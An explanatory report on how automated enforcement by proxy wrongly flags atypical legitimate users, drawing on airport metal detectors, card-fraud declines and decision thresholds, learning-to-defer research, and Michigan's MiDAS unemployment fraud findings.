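# How automated rule enforcement treats legitimate users who look like violators

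## Why rules enforced by proxy catch the wrong people

Automated rule enforcement uses software to find breaches of a rule and act on them, with little or no human judgement in individual cases. Banks use it to decline suspicious card payments, welfare agencies to find improper claims, social networks to remove posts and close accounts, and AI companies to block dangerous requests. The software seldom has direct evidence of a breach, so it usually relies on a proxy, which is an observable sign that the enforcer treats as evidence of a violation. A bank's system, for example, has no record of who is using a card, but it can detect a purchase unlike the owner's earlier ones.

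Some people follow a rule but still show the sign used as a proxy for breaking it. For example, a card used abroad may look stolen when its owner is on holiday. An atypical legitimate user is someone who follows the rule but shows the proxy more often than most people who follow it. Enforcement by proxy goes wrong more often for these users than for anyone else.

Enforcers use proxies because they have nothing better. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, describe proxies as stand-ins for what a decision-maker would ideally measure, and remark that decision-makers with the right answer for each case "would not need a proxy". Cen and Raghavan (2022) similarly argue in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that an enforcer who could identify in advance the people a rule misjudges would correct the rule for them. The operator therefore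 does not know, when it decides, which of its flags are mistakes. Cofone and Strandburg accept that a rough proxy can be reasonable as a first cut before a more expensive review, or where a better proxy would burden society more than the errors do.

Airport metal detectors are an everyday example. The violation is carrying a weapon and the proxy is metal on the body, which a traveller with an artificial knee always has. In *High prevalence of metal detector activation and its psychological impact*, Murgier, Cavaignac and Pailhé (2025) asked patients with one model of knee implant, and companions with no metal in their bodies, whether they had set off airport alarms. Among those who had flown, 51 of 64 patients had, compared with 5 of 37 companions. The survey relied on memory and counted travellers rather than trips through the gate. But 42 of the 51 patients said it had happened at every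 checkpoint, so the false alarms fell repeatedly on the same people rather than at random.

The Transportation Security Administration, which screens passengers at US airports, knew that its detectors flagged people with medical implants but kept relying on them. In a note to travellers with implants, TSA (2008) granted that people with genuine medical conditions "are not the problem" but refused to accept a doctor's letter, a card or an x-ray. It argued that people with weapons would soon forge such papers, and that an officer in a busy line has only a few seconds to spot a fake. It described a passenger who warned an officer about a pin in his hip, and a search found a gun strapped to his leg. The story supports checking people who explain themselves in advance, but TSA gave no figure for how often this happens, so it doesn't show how much danger accepting a medical card would add. TSA's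 later guidance page, *Implants & Internal Medical Devices*, prescribes a pat-down after an alarm. A crude proxy like this does limited damage when it leads only to a further check, but it would be intolerable if an alarm alone kept people off the plane.

### Fixed rules, data matching and learned models

Enforcement systems differ in how they use a proxy to decide what to flag. A fixed rule applies a condition that somebody wrote in advance. For example, it might sound an alarm above a certain amount of metal or hold any post that contains a certain word. The European Union's AI Act does not treat such systems as AI, since its definition, according to the European Commission's *Recital 12*, should exclude systems that run on "rules defined solely by natural persons". Anyone with access to a fixed rule can work out why it was triggered, but the rule does not cover any circumstance its writers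 left out.

Data matching compares two sets of records about the same people and reports where they disagree. Britain's National Fraud Initiative does this with the payrolls, benefit rolls and pension records of public bodies. The Cabinet Office's *National Fraud Initiative Privacy Notice* (2026) describes a match as a possible inconsistency and adds that "no assumption can be made" about fraud, error or any other explanation until a person has investigated. Two records can disagree because somebody lied, but also because a clerk mistyped a date or one database is a year older than the other. An agency that acts on the match alone may therefore treat an honest person as a fraudster.

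A learned model derives its criteria from past examples. It usually gives each case a score, and the system acts on scores above a threshold the operator chooses. Cen and Raghavan stress that the whole process relies on averages. Training typically minimises average error, and the usual performance measures are also averages, so a model can do well in general and badly for particular people. This can happen because the training data includes few people of a certain kind, because the model is too simple for the pattern, or because the operator applies it to a different population, as with a model trained on American criminal cases and used in Britain. It can also happen because the inputs leave out a fact that matters. Cen and Raghavan give the example of a computer science department that admits graduate students on their undergraduate subject and grades alone. It turns away good applicants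 who learned the field at work, and more data on subjects and grades would not help them.

Real systems mix these methods. The Cabinet Office, for one, uses the confirmed results of past investigations to tune its matching.

### A million users

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 5,000 break a rule. The base rate, the share of users who are violators, is 0.5%. The system catches 4,500 of them and misses the other 500, which are called false negatives. Of the 995,000 users who obey the rule, 40,000 are atypical. The system flags 10% of these atypical users and 0.5% of the other 955,000.

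| Group | Users | Flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | 5,000 | 4,500 | 90% |
| Atypical legitimate users | 40,000 | 4,000 | 10% |
| Typical legitimate users | 955,000 | 4,775 | 0.5% |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 13,275 | 1.3% |

A wrongful flag, which statisticians call a false positive, is a legitimate user or act that the system marks as a violation. There are 4,000 + 4,775 = 8,775 wrongful flags among the 995,000 legitimate users, a false positive rate of 0.88%. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 4,500 out of 13,275, or 34%.

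The operator can truthfully say that the system wrongly flags fewer than one in a hundred legitimate users, and a critic can truthfully say that about two in three flags are wrong. The first figure is a share of legitimate users and the second is a share of flags. Legitimate users outnumber violators by 199 to 1, so even a very small share of them is more people than nearly all the violators. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, therefore depends on the base rate of violators even when the system stays the same. If violators were ten times as common and the rates of detection and error did not change, precision would rise to 84%. If they were ten times rarer, it would fall to about 5%. A reviewer deciding how far to trust a flag needs to know the precision, while a legitimate user who wants to know her risk needs the false positive rate for people like her.

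Atypical legitimate users are wrongly flagged 10% of the time, twenty times the rate for typical ones. They make up 4% of legitimate users but receive 46% of the wrongful flags. The overall rate of 0.88% largely hides this because typical users dominate the average. Cofone and Strandburg illustrate the same effect with a system that is wrong in 10% of all cases, but in 3% of cases for one group and 35% for another.

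Repeated checks make matters worse. If the check ran every month and each result were independent, 72% of the atypical users would be wrongly flagged at least once within a year, compared with 6% of the typical ones. If the cause were instead a lasting trait, like a metal knee, the same 4,000 people would each be flagged twelve times.

Meta's published figures fit this arithmetic. The company enforces its content rules on Facebook and Instagram with both automated systems and human reviewers. According to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one removal in ten was a mistake, but these mistakes made up less than 0.1% of all content people produced. Both figures can be true because Meta removed less than 1% of all content. Precision has since been around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

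Even if at most one post in a thousand is wrongly removed, there could be as many as 100 million wrongful removals for every hundred billion posts. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that mistakes increase whenever the company removes more, even if precision stays the same. It also explains why Meta measures precision separately for each kind of violation before adding up the mistakes. Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter but fewer than ten million for violence and incitement, so a pooled figure would mostly describe spam. Averages can also hide short episodes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for a very brief part of late 2025, in a quarter when the rate of mistakes was otherwise steady.

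Live face recognition uses a learned model to compare passers-by with a list of wanted people. The campaign group Big Brother Watch's notice *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) gives the results of a British Transport Police trial that scanned more than 330,000 faces and produced one alert, which was false. The false positive rate was about 0.0003%, yet 100% of alerts were wrong. A single alert is very little to judge a system by, but the case shows that a tiny false positive rate is no evidence that an alert is correct.

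London's Metropolitan Police reported the same rate, 0.0003%, over more than three million faces. The BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reports that eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten alerts are too few to establish whether the system wrongly flags Black people more often, and the low overall rate doesn't establish it either. That would require a separate rate for each group, based on how many of its members walked past the cameras.

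### Where the errors come from

In both the million-user example and the airport example, enforcement catches the wrong people because the proxy is only loosely tied to the violation. The rule against weapons is sound, and the detector is right that there is metal in the knee, but metal is poor evidence of a weapon.

Even a much more accurate proxy can fail when the data is wrong. An official record that a registered voter is not a citizen is strong evidence of an improper registration if the record is correct and current. ProPublica's *Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that a federal data-matching tool flagged 74 people on the voter roll in Boone County, Missouri, as potential noncitizens, and more than half turned out to be citizens. When the county clerk, Brianna Lennon, pulled the paperwork, the second form was from a man who had registered at his naturalization ceremony, and it bore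 the initials of the member of her staff who had helped him. A federal record probably still listed him as a noncitizen.

The rule itself may also be too broad, so that it catches the wrong people even when the facts are recorded correctly. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher Schauer (1991) argues that legal rules are generalisations, which cover some cases they should leave out and miss others they should cover. A minimum driving age of sixteen is meant to secure responsible drivers, but it bars some careful fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. A restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule keeps out a well-behaved guide dog. Schauer contrasts a decision-maker who follows the rule's purpose and lets the dog in with one who treats the wording itself as a reason to refuse, even when the result is wrong. He sees some sense in the second approach, because rules also settle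 who has the power to decide. A waiter who may waive the rule for a guide dog may also waive it for a friend's poodle. Software that executes a fixed rule behaves like the second decision-maker unless its designers wrote in the exception.

Statistics on wrongful flags can easily miss overbroad rules. The owner of the guide dog did break the rule as written, so a count that accepts the rule leaves her out. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how the company estimates its own accuracy. Reviewers take samples of the content Meta has acted on and label each piece again as violating or not violating its policies. If a policy forbids a harmless post, removing that post counts as correct. A precision of 91% therefore reflects errors of detection and judgement, but does not measure whether the policies forbid too much.

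### What can follow a flag

An enforcer that cannot prevent all of these errors can still change what happens to the people they affect. One way is to match the response to the strength of the evidence. The enforcer can set the threshold for acting according to how much harm each kind of mistake does. It can use a fallback, a milder response than refusal, such as having a less capable AI model answer a doubtful request. Or it can offer verified access, which loosens restrictions for users whose identity and purpose it has checked in advance.

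Escalation means sending a doubtful case to a further check or a human reviewer, before or after the system acts. Examples include the airport pat-down and the investigation that should follow a data match.

Contestability is a person's practical ability to learn of a decision, see the reasons, answer them and have the decision changed. It overlaps with due process but applies equally to a private company that closes an account. One common measure is the overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that the enforcer reverses. It leaves out everyone who never appealed. A person can have one of these protections without another. Under the 2008 policy, a traveller with a metal knee could count on escalation, because the pat-down cleared her for that flight, but nothing she could show the officer would spare her another pat-down on the next flight.

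## Card payments declined as suspected fraud

A bank has only a moment to decide whether to approve a card payment. Banks have used software for this since the late 1990s. The software at first applied fixed rules that experts wrote, and later combined machine-learning models with fixed rules.

### From purchase to decision

When a customer pays by card, the shop's terminal or website asks the bank to authorise the payment. The request includes the amount, time and currency, the merchant's trade and country, and whether the customer is present. The bank can add the card's history, such as the average purchase and the number of countries where the owner has used it. A machine-learning model converts these details into a risk score. In *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017) describe how banks combine this score with fixed rules to pick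 out suspicious transactions, which analysts then examine in a monitoring centre that runs day and night.

*Payment fraud detection*, a guide from Stripe, which processes payments and sells a fraud detection system, lists three possible responses to a suspicious purchase: decline it, ask the buyer to prove who they are, or send it to manual review. Online, buyers often prove their identity through 3D Secure, in which the card's issuer asks them to confirm the payment, for example with a code from a text message. Merchants who use Stripe can require 3D Secure for one range of risk scores and block purchases that score above a higher threshold. They can also add fixed rules, such as a velocity check, which counts how often the same card, device or internet address appears within a short time. Either the merchant's screening or the bank's can therefore stop an online purchase, and the customer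 may not learn which one did.

### Habits that resemble theft

According to Wedge and colleagues, early fraud rules checked whether the amount was above a limit or the purchase was in a different country. An expensive holiday abroad could trigger both. Learned models replaced the fixed limits with comparisons to the owner's usual behaviour, but an unusual purchase still raises the fraud score. If the owner normally uses a card at one time of day, a purchase at a very different hour might be a sign of fraud, or the owner might have started working nights.

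FICO's Falcon software scores card payments for banks. The company's undated post *New Fraud Analytics Learn from Global Behavior* describes a cardholder who often pays for flights and hotels at home and then, for the first time, pays a large taxi fare abroad. The fare looks risky on its own, but the software lowers the risk score by comparing the cardholder with other frequent travellers, for whom foreign taxis are ordinary. In other cases, the customer's own record helps. PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Fraud Controls as False Declines Rise* gives the example of a $5,000 payment to an online casino, which looks like fraud until the bank finds ten transactions without problems by the same customer over the previous six months. Someone making a first large purchase on a new card has no such record, and comparing her with other customers won't help much if few of them shop as she does.

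### A test on one bank's transactions

Wedge and colleagues measured how much a card's history could reduce wrongful flags. They used data from the Spanish bank BBVA on about 900 million transactions, made with 7.1 million cards over roughly three years. The bank had 122,913 reports of fraudulent card use, or about one for every 7,400 transactions. The researchers used software to generate more than 230 features, many of which summarized how the owner had used the card before. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and tested it on 1.852 million transactions that were not used in training.

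The researchers first set the threshold so that each system caught about 89% of frauds. BBVA's existing scores, which used only the details of the transaction itself, flagged 289,124 legitimate transactions, while the new model flagged 53,592. But the researchers estimated that the new model cost the bank more, because the frauds it missed were larger. They therefore multiplied each estimated probability of fraud by the purchase amount before applying the threshold. Some of the wrongful flags returned, but the model caught more of the expensive frauds.

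| System | Wrongful flags | Missed frauds | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing scores | 289,124 | 4,741 | €444,560 |
| New model | 53,592 | 5,247 | €678,283 |
| New model, weighted by amount | 133,254 | 4,729 | €255,066 |

The weighted version made 54% fewer wrongful flags than BBVA's scores and missed almost the same number of frauds. Its precision was 22%, up from about 12%, so nearly four in five of its flags were still wrong.

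The researchers tested the model by replaying past transactions and had not yet tried it on live payments. Every card in the test had been used fraudulently at some point, so about one transaction in 43 was fraudulent. Precision would probably be much lower in the bank's ordinary traffic, where fraud is far rarer.

The cost estimate also assigns a very low cost to wrongful declines. It assumes that half of the refused sales go through on a second attempt. For the other half, it counts only the bank's lost interchange fee, the 1.75% that a card's issuer collects from the merchant's bank. In this estimate, each wrongful flag by the existing scores therefore costs about €1.10 on average, while a missed fraud costs the full amount of the purchase.

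### Who gets declined, and how often

People who spend a lot have more legitimate spending at risk of being declined. FICO's *To Boost Customer Centricity, Focus on Your High Spenders*, also undated, reports that roughly 75% of the value of wrongly declined purchases came from the highest-spending 20% of accounts. Those accounts were also responsible for 70% of all spending, so a dollar of their legitimate spending was only about 1.3 times as likely to be declined as a dollar of anyone else's. But the average high-spending account had about twelve times as much legitimate spending declined as the average among other accounts.

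FICO proposed an exception to the banks' fixed rules. A bank that blocks cards when the Falcon fraud score is above 950 would also agree not to block a high spender whose purchase scored below 100. FICO tested this on a representative set of cards and estimated that it would add about $1.8 million a year in revenue, enough to offset the extra fraud. Purchases with such low scores are presumably declined because a cruder rule overrides the model. The exception would help only profitable customers, so a low spender whose purchase had an equally low score would still be declined.

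Estimates of wrongful declines vary widely, and most come from companies that sell a remedy or from research that such companies paid for. Marchini and Van Dyke (2015), in *Overcoming False Positives*, estimated that 15% of US cardholders had at least one purchase wrongly declined in a year, worth a total of $118 billion. Riskified, which sells fraud screening to online merchants, commissioned the work from the research firm Javelin. According to PYMNTS's *The Truth About False Positives' 3X Factor*, the research put declined purchases at 127 million and losses to actual card fraud at $9 billion.

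Those figures work out to an average of about $930 per declined purchase. But only 40% of the affected cardholders reported a decline on a purchase over $250, so the average is plausible only if a minority of declined purchases were very large. The $118 billion is the value of the refused payments, so merchants lost less than that if some customers tried again or used another card.

In Javelin's survey, 24% of younger consumers and 22% of people earning $100,000 or more reported a wrongful decline, compared with 15% of all cardholders. PYMNTS says younger consumers had a higher rate because they shop more often at high-risk merchants. Marchini (2018), in *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines*, found that three years later, in 2017, 6.7% of US consumers experienced a wrongful decline, though consumers are a broader group than cardholders.

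The dollar estimates are even harder to reconcile. ATM Marketplace reports an estimate of $264 billion for the United States in 2016, from a survey with the research firm Aite Group. That is more than double Javelin's figure for 2014. FICO's *Overlimit Authorizations* cites a Datos Insights estimate of $213 billion worldwide in 2025. The global figure is lower than the American one from nine years earlier, even though it seems to include refusals for reasons other than suspected fraud.

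Estimates of the share of online purchases that merchants or banks wrongly refuse also vary. Finextra's *Are false declines costing you more than actual fraud?* repeats a US figure of 11% from Worldpay, a payment processor, while Business Age's *how retailers can combat the spiralling issue of false positive card declines* gives a figure of up to 15% of all remote card payments. Merchants tend to report lower rates. In Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report*, based on a survey of more than 1,200 merchants by the Merchant Risk Council, a trade association, 65% put their own rate between 2% and 10%, mostly towards the lower end.

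These figures are merchants' guesses about their own mistakes. Among members of the association, 41% put their rate below 2%, whereas 44% of the larger non-member companies put theirs above 5%. Visa's payment businesses commissioned the survey, and Visa uses it to promote its fraud tools in *Why payment success rate is now a fraud metric*. According to a disclaimer there, most of the results are "directional only".

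The *Joint EBA-ECB report on payment fraud* (2025) puts fraud in the European Economic Area at €4.2 billion in 2024, or around 0.002% of the value of all payments, including cards and bank transfers. Its headline findings include no comparable figure for legitimate payments refused. The available evidence supports the claim that wrongful declines are common, but without such a figure it does not support any particular total.

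### When to approve, check or decline

A bank can derive the threshold for declining from the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a purchase is fraudulent, F the cost of declining a legitimate purchase and M the cost of missing a fraud. Approving costs M if the purchase turns out to be fraudulent, so its expected cost is pM. Declining costs F if the purchase is legitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Declining is cheaper when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which rearranges to:

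p > F/(F + M)

If a wrongful decline costs 10 and a missed fraud costs 90, the bank should decline a purchase whenever the probability of fraud exceeds 10%. Just above that threshold, about nine in ten of the people it refuses are honest. The rule only works if its fraud scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 10% of purchases scored at 10% are fraudulent.

Any threshold therefore implies a cost for refusing an honest customer, even if nobody chose that cost deliberately. Alves, Sampaio and colleagues (2023), in *FiFAR*, infer this cost from the threshold for a model that screens applications to open bank accounts. They set the threshold at 5.1%, at which the model flagged 5% of legitimate applicants. By the formula, a wrongful rejection then costs about one nineteenth as much as a missed fraud. Wedge and colleagues set the cost of a wrongful refusal (F) at 0.875% of the purchase and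 the cost of a missed fraud (M) at the full amount, which would put the threshold below 0.9%. A bank that applied those figures literally would refuse more than a hundred honest purchases to stop one fraud of the same size.

The formula also helps explain why large purchases attract suspicion. If F stays at 10 while M equals the price, the threshold is 33% for a purchase of 20 and 1% for a purchase of 990. An honest customer is therefore more likely to be refused when she buys something expensive, even if the model assigns both purchases the same probability of fraud.

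F, the cost of a wrongful decline, should include more than the lost fee. American Banker's *Consumers have little patience for false card declines* cites research by Fiserv, which provides card services to banks, in which monthly spending was 15% lower on cards with two or more wrongful declines over six months than on cards with none. That figure still leaves out the harm to customers, such as a traveller who can't pay for a hotel room, so a threshold based only on the bank's costs will be too strict from the customer's point of view.

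The bank can often check a purchase before approving or declining it. Suppose a check costs k and always shows whether the purchase is fraudulent. Checking has a lower expected cost than approving when k < pM, or p > k/M, and a lower expected cost than declining when k < (1 − p)F, or p < 1 − k/F. With F = 10, M = 90 and k = 1, checking is the best choice when p is between 1.1% and 90%. The table shows the expected cost of each response.

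| Probability of fraud | Approve | Check | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.90 | 1.00 | 9.90 |
| 5% | 4.50 | 1.00 | 9.50 |
| 50% | 45.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 95% | 85.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Without the check, the bank would refuse everyone above the 10% threshold. A cheap and reliable check lets through nearly all of the honest customers in that group. The advantage shrinks as the check gets more expensive, and in this example it disappears once k reaches 9.

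A bank can check a payment without involving the customer. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) gives an example in which a bank can pay for the account's recent transactions or for a report on the device before using its models to decide on the payment. If the merchant is unfamiliar, the transaction history may be enough to show that the purchase is normal.

### Checks that honest customers fail

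Real checks are less reliable than this. In FICO's *Survey*, an undated survey of British consumers, around 20% said their providers had the wrong mobile number for them. A code sent to that number never reaches the customer, so an honest person fails the check. Other customers may have no signal abroad or find the procedure hard to use.

Fraud can also get past identity checks. The EBA and ECB found that strong customer authentication, which requires extra proof of identity, remains effective against the frauds it was designed to stop, but they also found a rise in fraud that manipulates the payer. A customer tricked into sending money will pass an identity check because she owns the account.

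If 20% of honest customers fail the check and 10% of fraudsters pass it, the expected cost of checking rises from k to k + 0.2(1 − p)F + 0.1pM. With the same costs as before, the check is now the best choice when the probability of fraud is between about 3.6% and 41%, compared with 1.1% to 90% before.

For customers who fail the check 60% of the time, checking is worthwhile only when the probability of fraud is between 8% and 23%. If one of them makes a purchase with a 5% probability of fraud, checking has an expected cost of 7.15, compared with 4.50 for approving it. A bank that sets its limits by the average customer would check her anyway and, if the purchase was legitimate, would probably refuse it. The bank could give her another way to confirm the payment, or approve at a higher level of risk when it has reason to think the check won't work for her.

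### Sending cases to the analysts who handle them best

Some doubtful cases go to human analysts, whose time is limited. The simplest policy is to send them the cases where the fraud model's predictions are least certain. A method called learning to defer also accounts for whether an analyst would do any better. A second model, trained on analysts' past decisions, estimates how likely each analyst is to judge a case correctly. The case goes to the analyst most likely to be right, or stays with the fraud model if no analyst is likely to do better.

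Assigning each case to whoever would judge it best may be impossible, because one excellent analyst could end up with more cases than she can review in a day. Suppose she has time for only one of two remaining cases, and a model will decide the other. On the first, the model would be right 90% of the time and the analyst 95%. On the second, the model would be right 60% of the time and the analyst 80%. Her review helps more on the second case, where it raises the chance of a correct decision by 20 percentage points instead of 5. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to whole batches of cases. Its method gives more weight to expensive errors and searches for the best set of assignments within each analyst's limit.

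Few records of real analysts' decisions are public, so researchers test these methods on simulated decisions. The cases come from the Bank Account Fraud datasets, which Jesus, Pombal and colleagues generated from anonymised applications to open a bank account (*Turning the Tables*, 2022). Their team and both teams led by Alves include researchers at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection. The datasets do not cover card purchases. A wrongful flag on an account application can leave an honest person without an account.

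In the 2024 tests, nine simulated analysts and a learned model shared the cases that an earlier model had flagged. The method reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. It clearly beat an established form of learning to defer in five of six scenarios, and the result in the sixth was inconclusive.

Carefully matching cases to analysts did less well in the earlier FiFAR tests, which used 50 simulated analysts. When the analysts were a mixture of types, a simple policy usually did best. It rejected the applications with the highest scores, assigned the next highest to analysts at random and approved the rest. In one typical setting, this cut the penalty for errors from 918 for the model alone to about 750, while the best matching method cut it to about 768. Matching did better when the analysts followed simpler patterns. It therefore depends on predicting people's mistakes, and a bank may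 have too few examples of those mistakes to learn from. Neither set of tests establishes how well real reviewers would perform.

In the FiFAR results, the model alone also wrongly rejected legitimate applicants aged 50 or over about three times as often as younger ones. Sharing the work with the mixed team of analysts left this gap roughly unchanged. When the researchers used only analysts they had programmed to be harder on older applicants, the gap grew to as much as five to one. Yet this biased team produced the lowest total cost in the tests, because the cost formula counts errors regardless of who suffers them. A bank that tunes its deferral system to reduce total cost could therefore make matters worse for older customers without noticing.

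More recent work deals with problems that arise when cases queue for analysts. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) argues that the decision to send a case to a reviewer should depend on how busy the reviewers are, as well as on whether they would judge it better than the software. A long wait makes a check worse for the customer. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) accounts for analysts getting tired, and keeps cases with the software when the analysts are likely to perform badly. *PixSim* (2026) simulates instant payments, where the bank can hold a suspicious payment only for a limited time. If no analyst reaches it in time, the payment goes through.

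Choosing whether the model or the analyst decides also has limits. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) uses a small artificial task in which the model has one piece of information and the human has another. Even a perfect choice of which one decides does worse than combining what both know. For example, a bank's model might have the card's whole history, while the analyst has just heard the customer explain that she is on her honeymoon. An analyst who has both can make a better decision than one who has only the call.

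### Why a declined purchase leaves no answer

Banks and merchants learn which purchases were fraudulent mainly from fraud reports and chargebacks (payments that a bank reverses after the cardholder disputes them). Stripe advises merchants to feed both back into their models. But a declined purchase takes no money, so nobody disputes it. A thief moves on to another card, while the card's owner may pay in cash or give up. The bank has the same record in both cases unless somebody contacts it or passes a later check.

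Counting declined payments as fraud biases the model's retraining. Suppose customers attempt 1,000 hotel bookings abroad, of which 30 are fraudulent. The bank declines 600 bookings, including 20 of the frauds, and approves 400, including the other 10. If it treats every decline as a fraud, the new training data will contain 610 apparent frauds, a rate of 61% instead of the true 3%. The retrained model will then rate hotel bookings abroad as even riskier, and the bank's own declines will look like evidence for that rating.

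Leaving out the declined purchases avoids that loop, but the bank then has only the 400 approved bookings, which had looked safest and had a fraud rate of 2.5%. It learns nothing from the 580 honest customers it turned away. If the bank refuses every purchase of a certain kind, a new model will have no evidence that most of them are harmless.

The same gap makes wrongful declines hard to count, which helps explain why the industry's estimates disagree so much. Even careful research depends on incomplete labels. Wedge and colleagues could match only 111,897 of the 122,913 reports of fraudulent card use to a transaction, so some of the purchases they counted as legitimate may have been frauds. The Feedzai tests avoid this problem because every synthetic application has a label, including those the system rejects, but a real bank doesn't have such complete labels.

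One remedy is to approve a small random sample of the purchases that the system would otherwise decline, and wait to see which of them customers dispute. The extra cost rises as the probability of fraud moves further above the threshold. With F = 10 and M = 90, approving a purchase with a 12% probability of fraud costs an extra 2 on average, compared with 40 at 50%. Alves, Leitão and colleagues suggest also assigning some cases to reviewers at random, so that the bank can compare the reviewers fairly and collect better data for retraining.

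A reliable identity check would prevent the same fraud as a decline, with less harm to honest customers, because they could still pay. The bank would also learn whether its suspicion was right. But it must not record every failed check as fraud, because customers with out-of-date phone numbers would then be labelled as fraudsters in the training data, and the next model would be more likely to flag people like them.

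## Michigan's automated unemployment fraud findings, 2013–2015

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software to automatically issue fraud findings against people who had claimed unemployment benefits and did not answer a questionnaire. The agency demanded up to five times the disputed money from them. It later reversed most of the findings.

The software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), cost $47 million, according to FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016). It combined data matching with fixed rules and was not a learned model. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The agency supplied the rules, known as logic trees, and a contractor, FAST Enterprises,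 coded them.

### From a mismatch to a finding of fraud

A case usually began when a former employer objected to a claim, for example by reporting that the claimant had quit, or when MiDAS found a discrepancy between the benefits someone had received and the wages employers had reported. MiDAS searched records going back six years, so many of the people it flagged had long since stopped claiming benefits.

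MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, which Judge Alice Batchelder describes in her dissent in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), decided by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. The questionnaire asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, and then why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. The second question had eight possible answers, and the software decided the case based only on the answer to that question.

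| Claimant's response | Automatic result |
|---|---|
| Needed the money; someone else reported for her; someone else filed her claim | Fraud |
| Had not yet been paid; reported net instead of gross pay; misunderstood the reporting rules; thought her employer reported her earnings | Overpayment by mistake |
| Other | No automatic decision |
| No reply by the deadline | Fraud |

The software ignored a "No" to the question about intent. The only answer it offered a claimant who believed she had met the conditions for benefits was "Other". The form did not contain the word "fraud", explain what the agency suspected or warn that failing to respond would count as guilt.

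Claimants who had chosen electronic contact had ten days to reply. The District Court says those contacted on paper had 14 days, although the form that Batchelder quotes had to reach the agency within ten days of mailing. The agency mailed forms to old addresses, or sent a generic email asking people to check online accounts they no longer used. According to a US Department of Labor investigation that Batchelder cites, most of the automated fraud findings resulted from claimants not responding.

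The agency treated a mismatch between records as evidence of an overpayment, and failure to answer its questionnaire as evidence that the claimant had lied on purpose. But a claimant who had moved might never have seen the questionnaire. Michelle Davison, one of the plaintiffs in the case, updated her address with the agency by phone in December 2014. The agency did not resend the questionnaire it had mailed to her old address, and in January it issued a fraud finding. She said she learned of the finding only when the IRS seized her tax refund. She won a late appeal in 2017.

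Claimants had 30 days to appeal a fraud finding. They had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of twice the overpayment, or four times if the overpayment was $500 or more. Interest ran at 1% a month. If claimants did not pay, the agency intercepted their tax refunds and then garnished their wages. A former agency director testified that no other state had so high a penalty. The letters gave a phone number for questions, but Batchelder reports that state auditors found the agency left more than 90% of calls to it unanswered.

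### Spreading a quarter's wages over thirteen weeks

Claimants reported their earnings weekly, but employers reported wages quarterly. To compare the two, MiDAS divided the quarterly total by 13 and treated the result as the claimant's pay in every week.

Suppose Rosa works at trade shows. In one quarter she works seven weeks at $1,300 a week and has no work for the other six. She claims a $300 benefit for each of those six weeks and truthfully reports that she earned nothing in them. Her employer reports $9,100 for the quarter, which averages $700 a week.

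| | Seven weeks with work | Six weeks without work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual weekly pay | $1,300 | $0 |
| Weekly benefit | $0 | $300 |
| Weekly pay after spreading | $700 | $700 |

If $700 is enough to cancel a week's benefit, Rosa appears to have taken $1,800 (6 × $300) by hiding her earnings. The penalty is four times that, or $7,200, so the agency demands $9,000. Interest at 1% a month, compounded daily, adds about $1,150 in the first year.

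The quarterly total is consistent with Rosa's account, but it is equally consistent with someone earning $700 every week and lying about it. Only weekly pay records could show which was true. Quarterly wages were too coarse for the purpose, much like the travel records Britain later relied on to stop child benefit. Averaging also works worst for the people an unemployment agency deals with. Most have recently lost a job or will soon find one, and unless that happens exactly at the end of a quarter, their pay within the quarter will be uneven.

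CSG Government Solutions, the agency's consultant, had recommended spreading earnings when an employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible information, so an employer's failure to respond could count against the claimant.

Khadija Cole, another plaintiff, received a notice listing her wages as exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks in 2014. The agency demanded that she repay $4,706 in benefits and pay $18,824 in penalties. Cole later admitted fraud in a settlement during her bankruptcy, so her case does not establish that she was honest. But the identical weekly figures look much more like an average than a record of her actual pay.

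### What the state's reviews found

The first review results came out in December 2016. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency had reviewed 22,427 of 53,633 computer findings and upheld 1,462, reversing about 93% of those it reviewed. The reviewed findings were not a random sample of all fraud cases. The Associated Press (2017) describes the 93% as the error rate in cases that the software had decided automatically.

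Some accounts, including the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc.* (2019), credit the figure to the state's Auditor General. The plaintiffs' lawyers later conceded that they had taken it from news articles and that the state had never produced such an audit report. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, had released the data, which came from the agency itself.

*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives the results of the final review, which covered far more cases.

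| How the agency first decided | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

The agency later judged that about 15% of the fully automated fraud findings were correct, compared with 56% of findings that involved an investigator. But an investigator was not an independent check, because staff could apply the same logic trees as the software and often worked from the same averaged wages.

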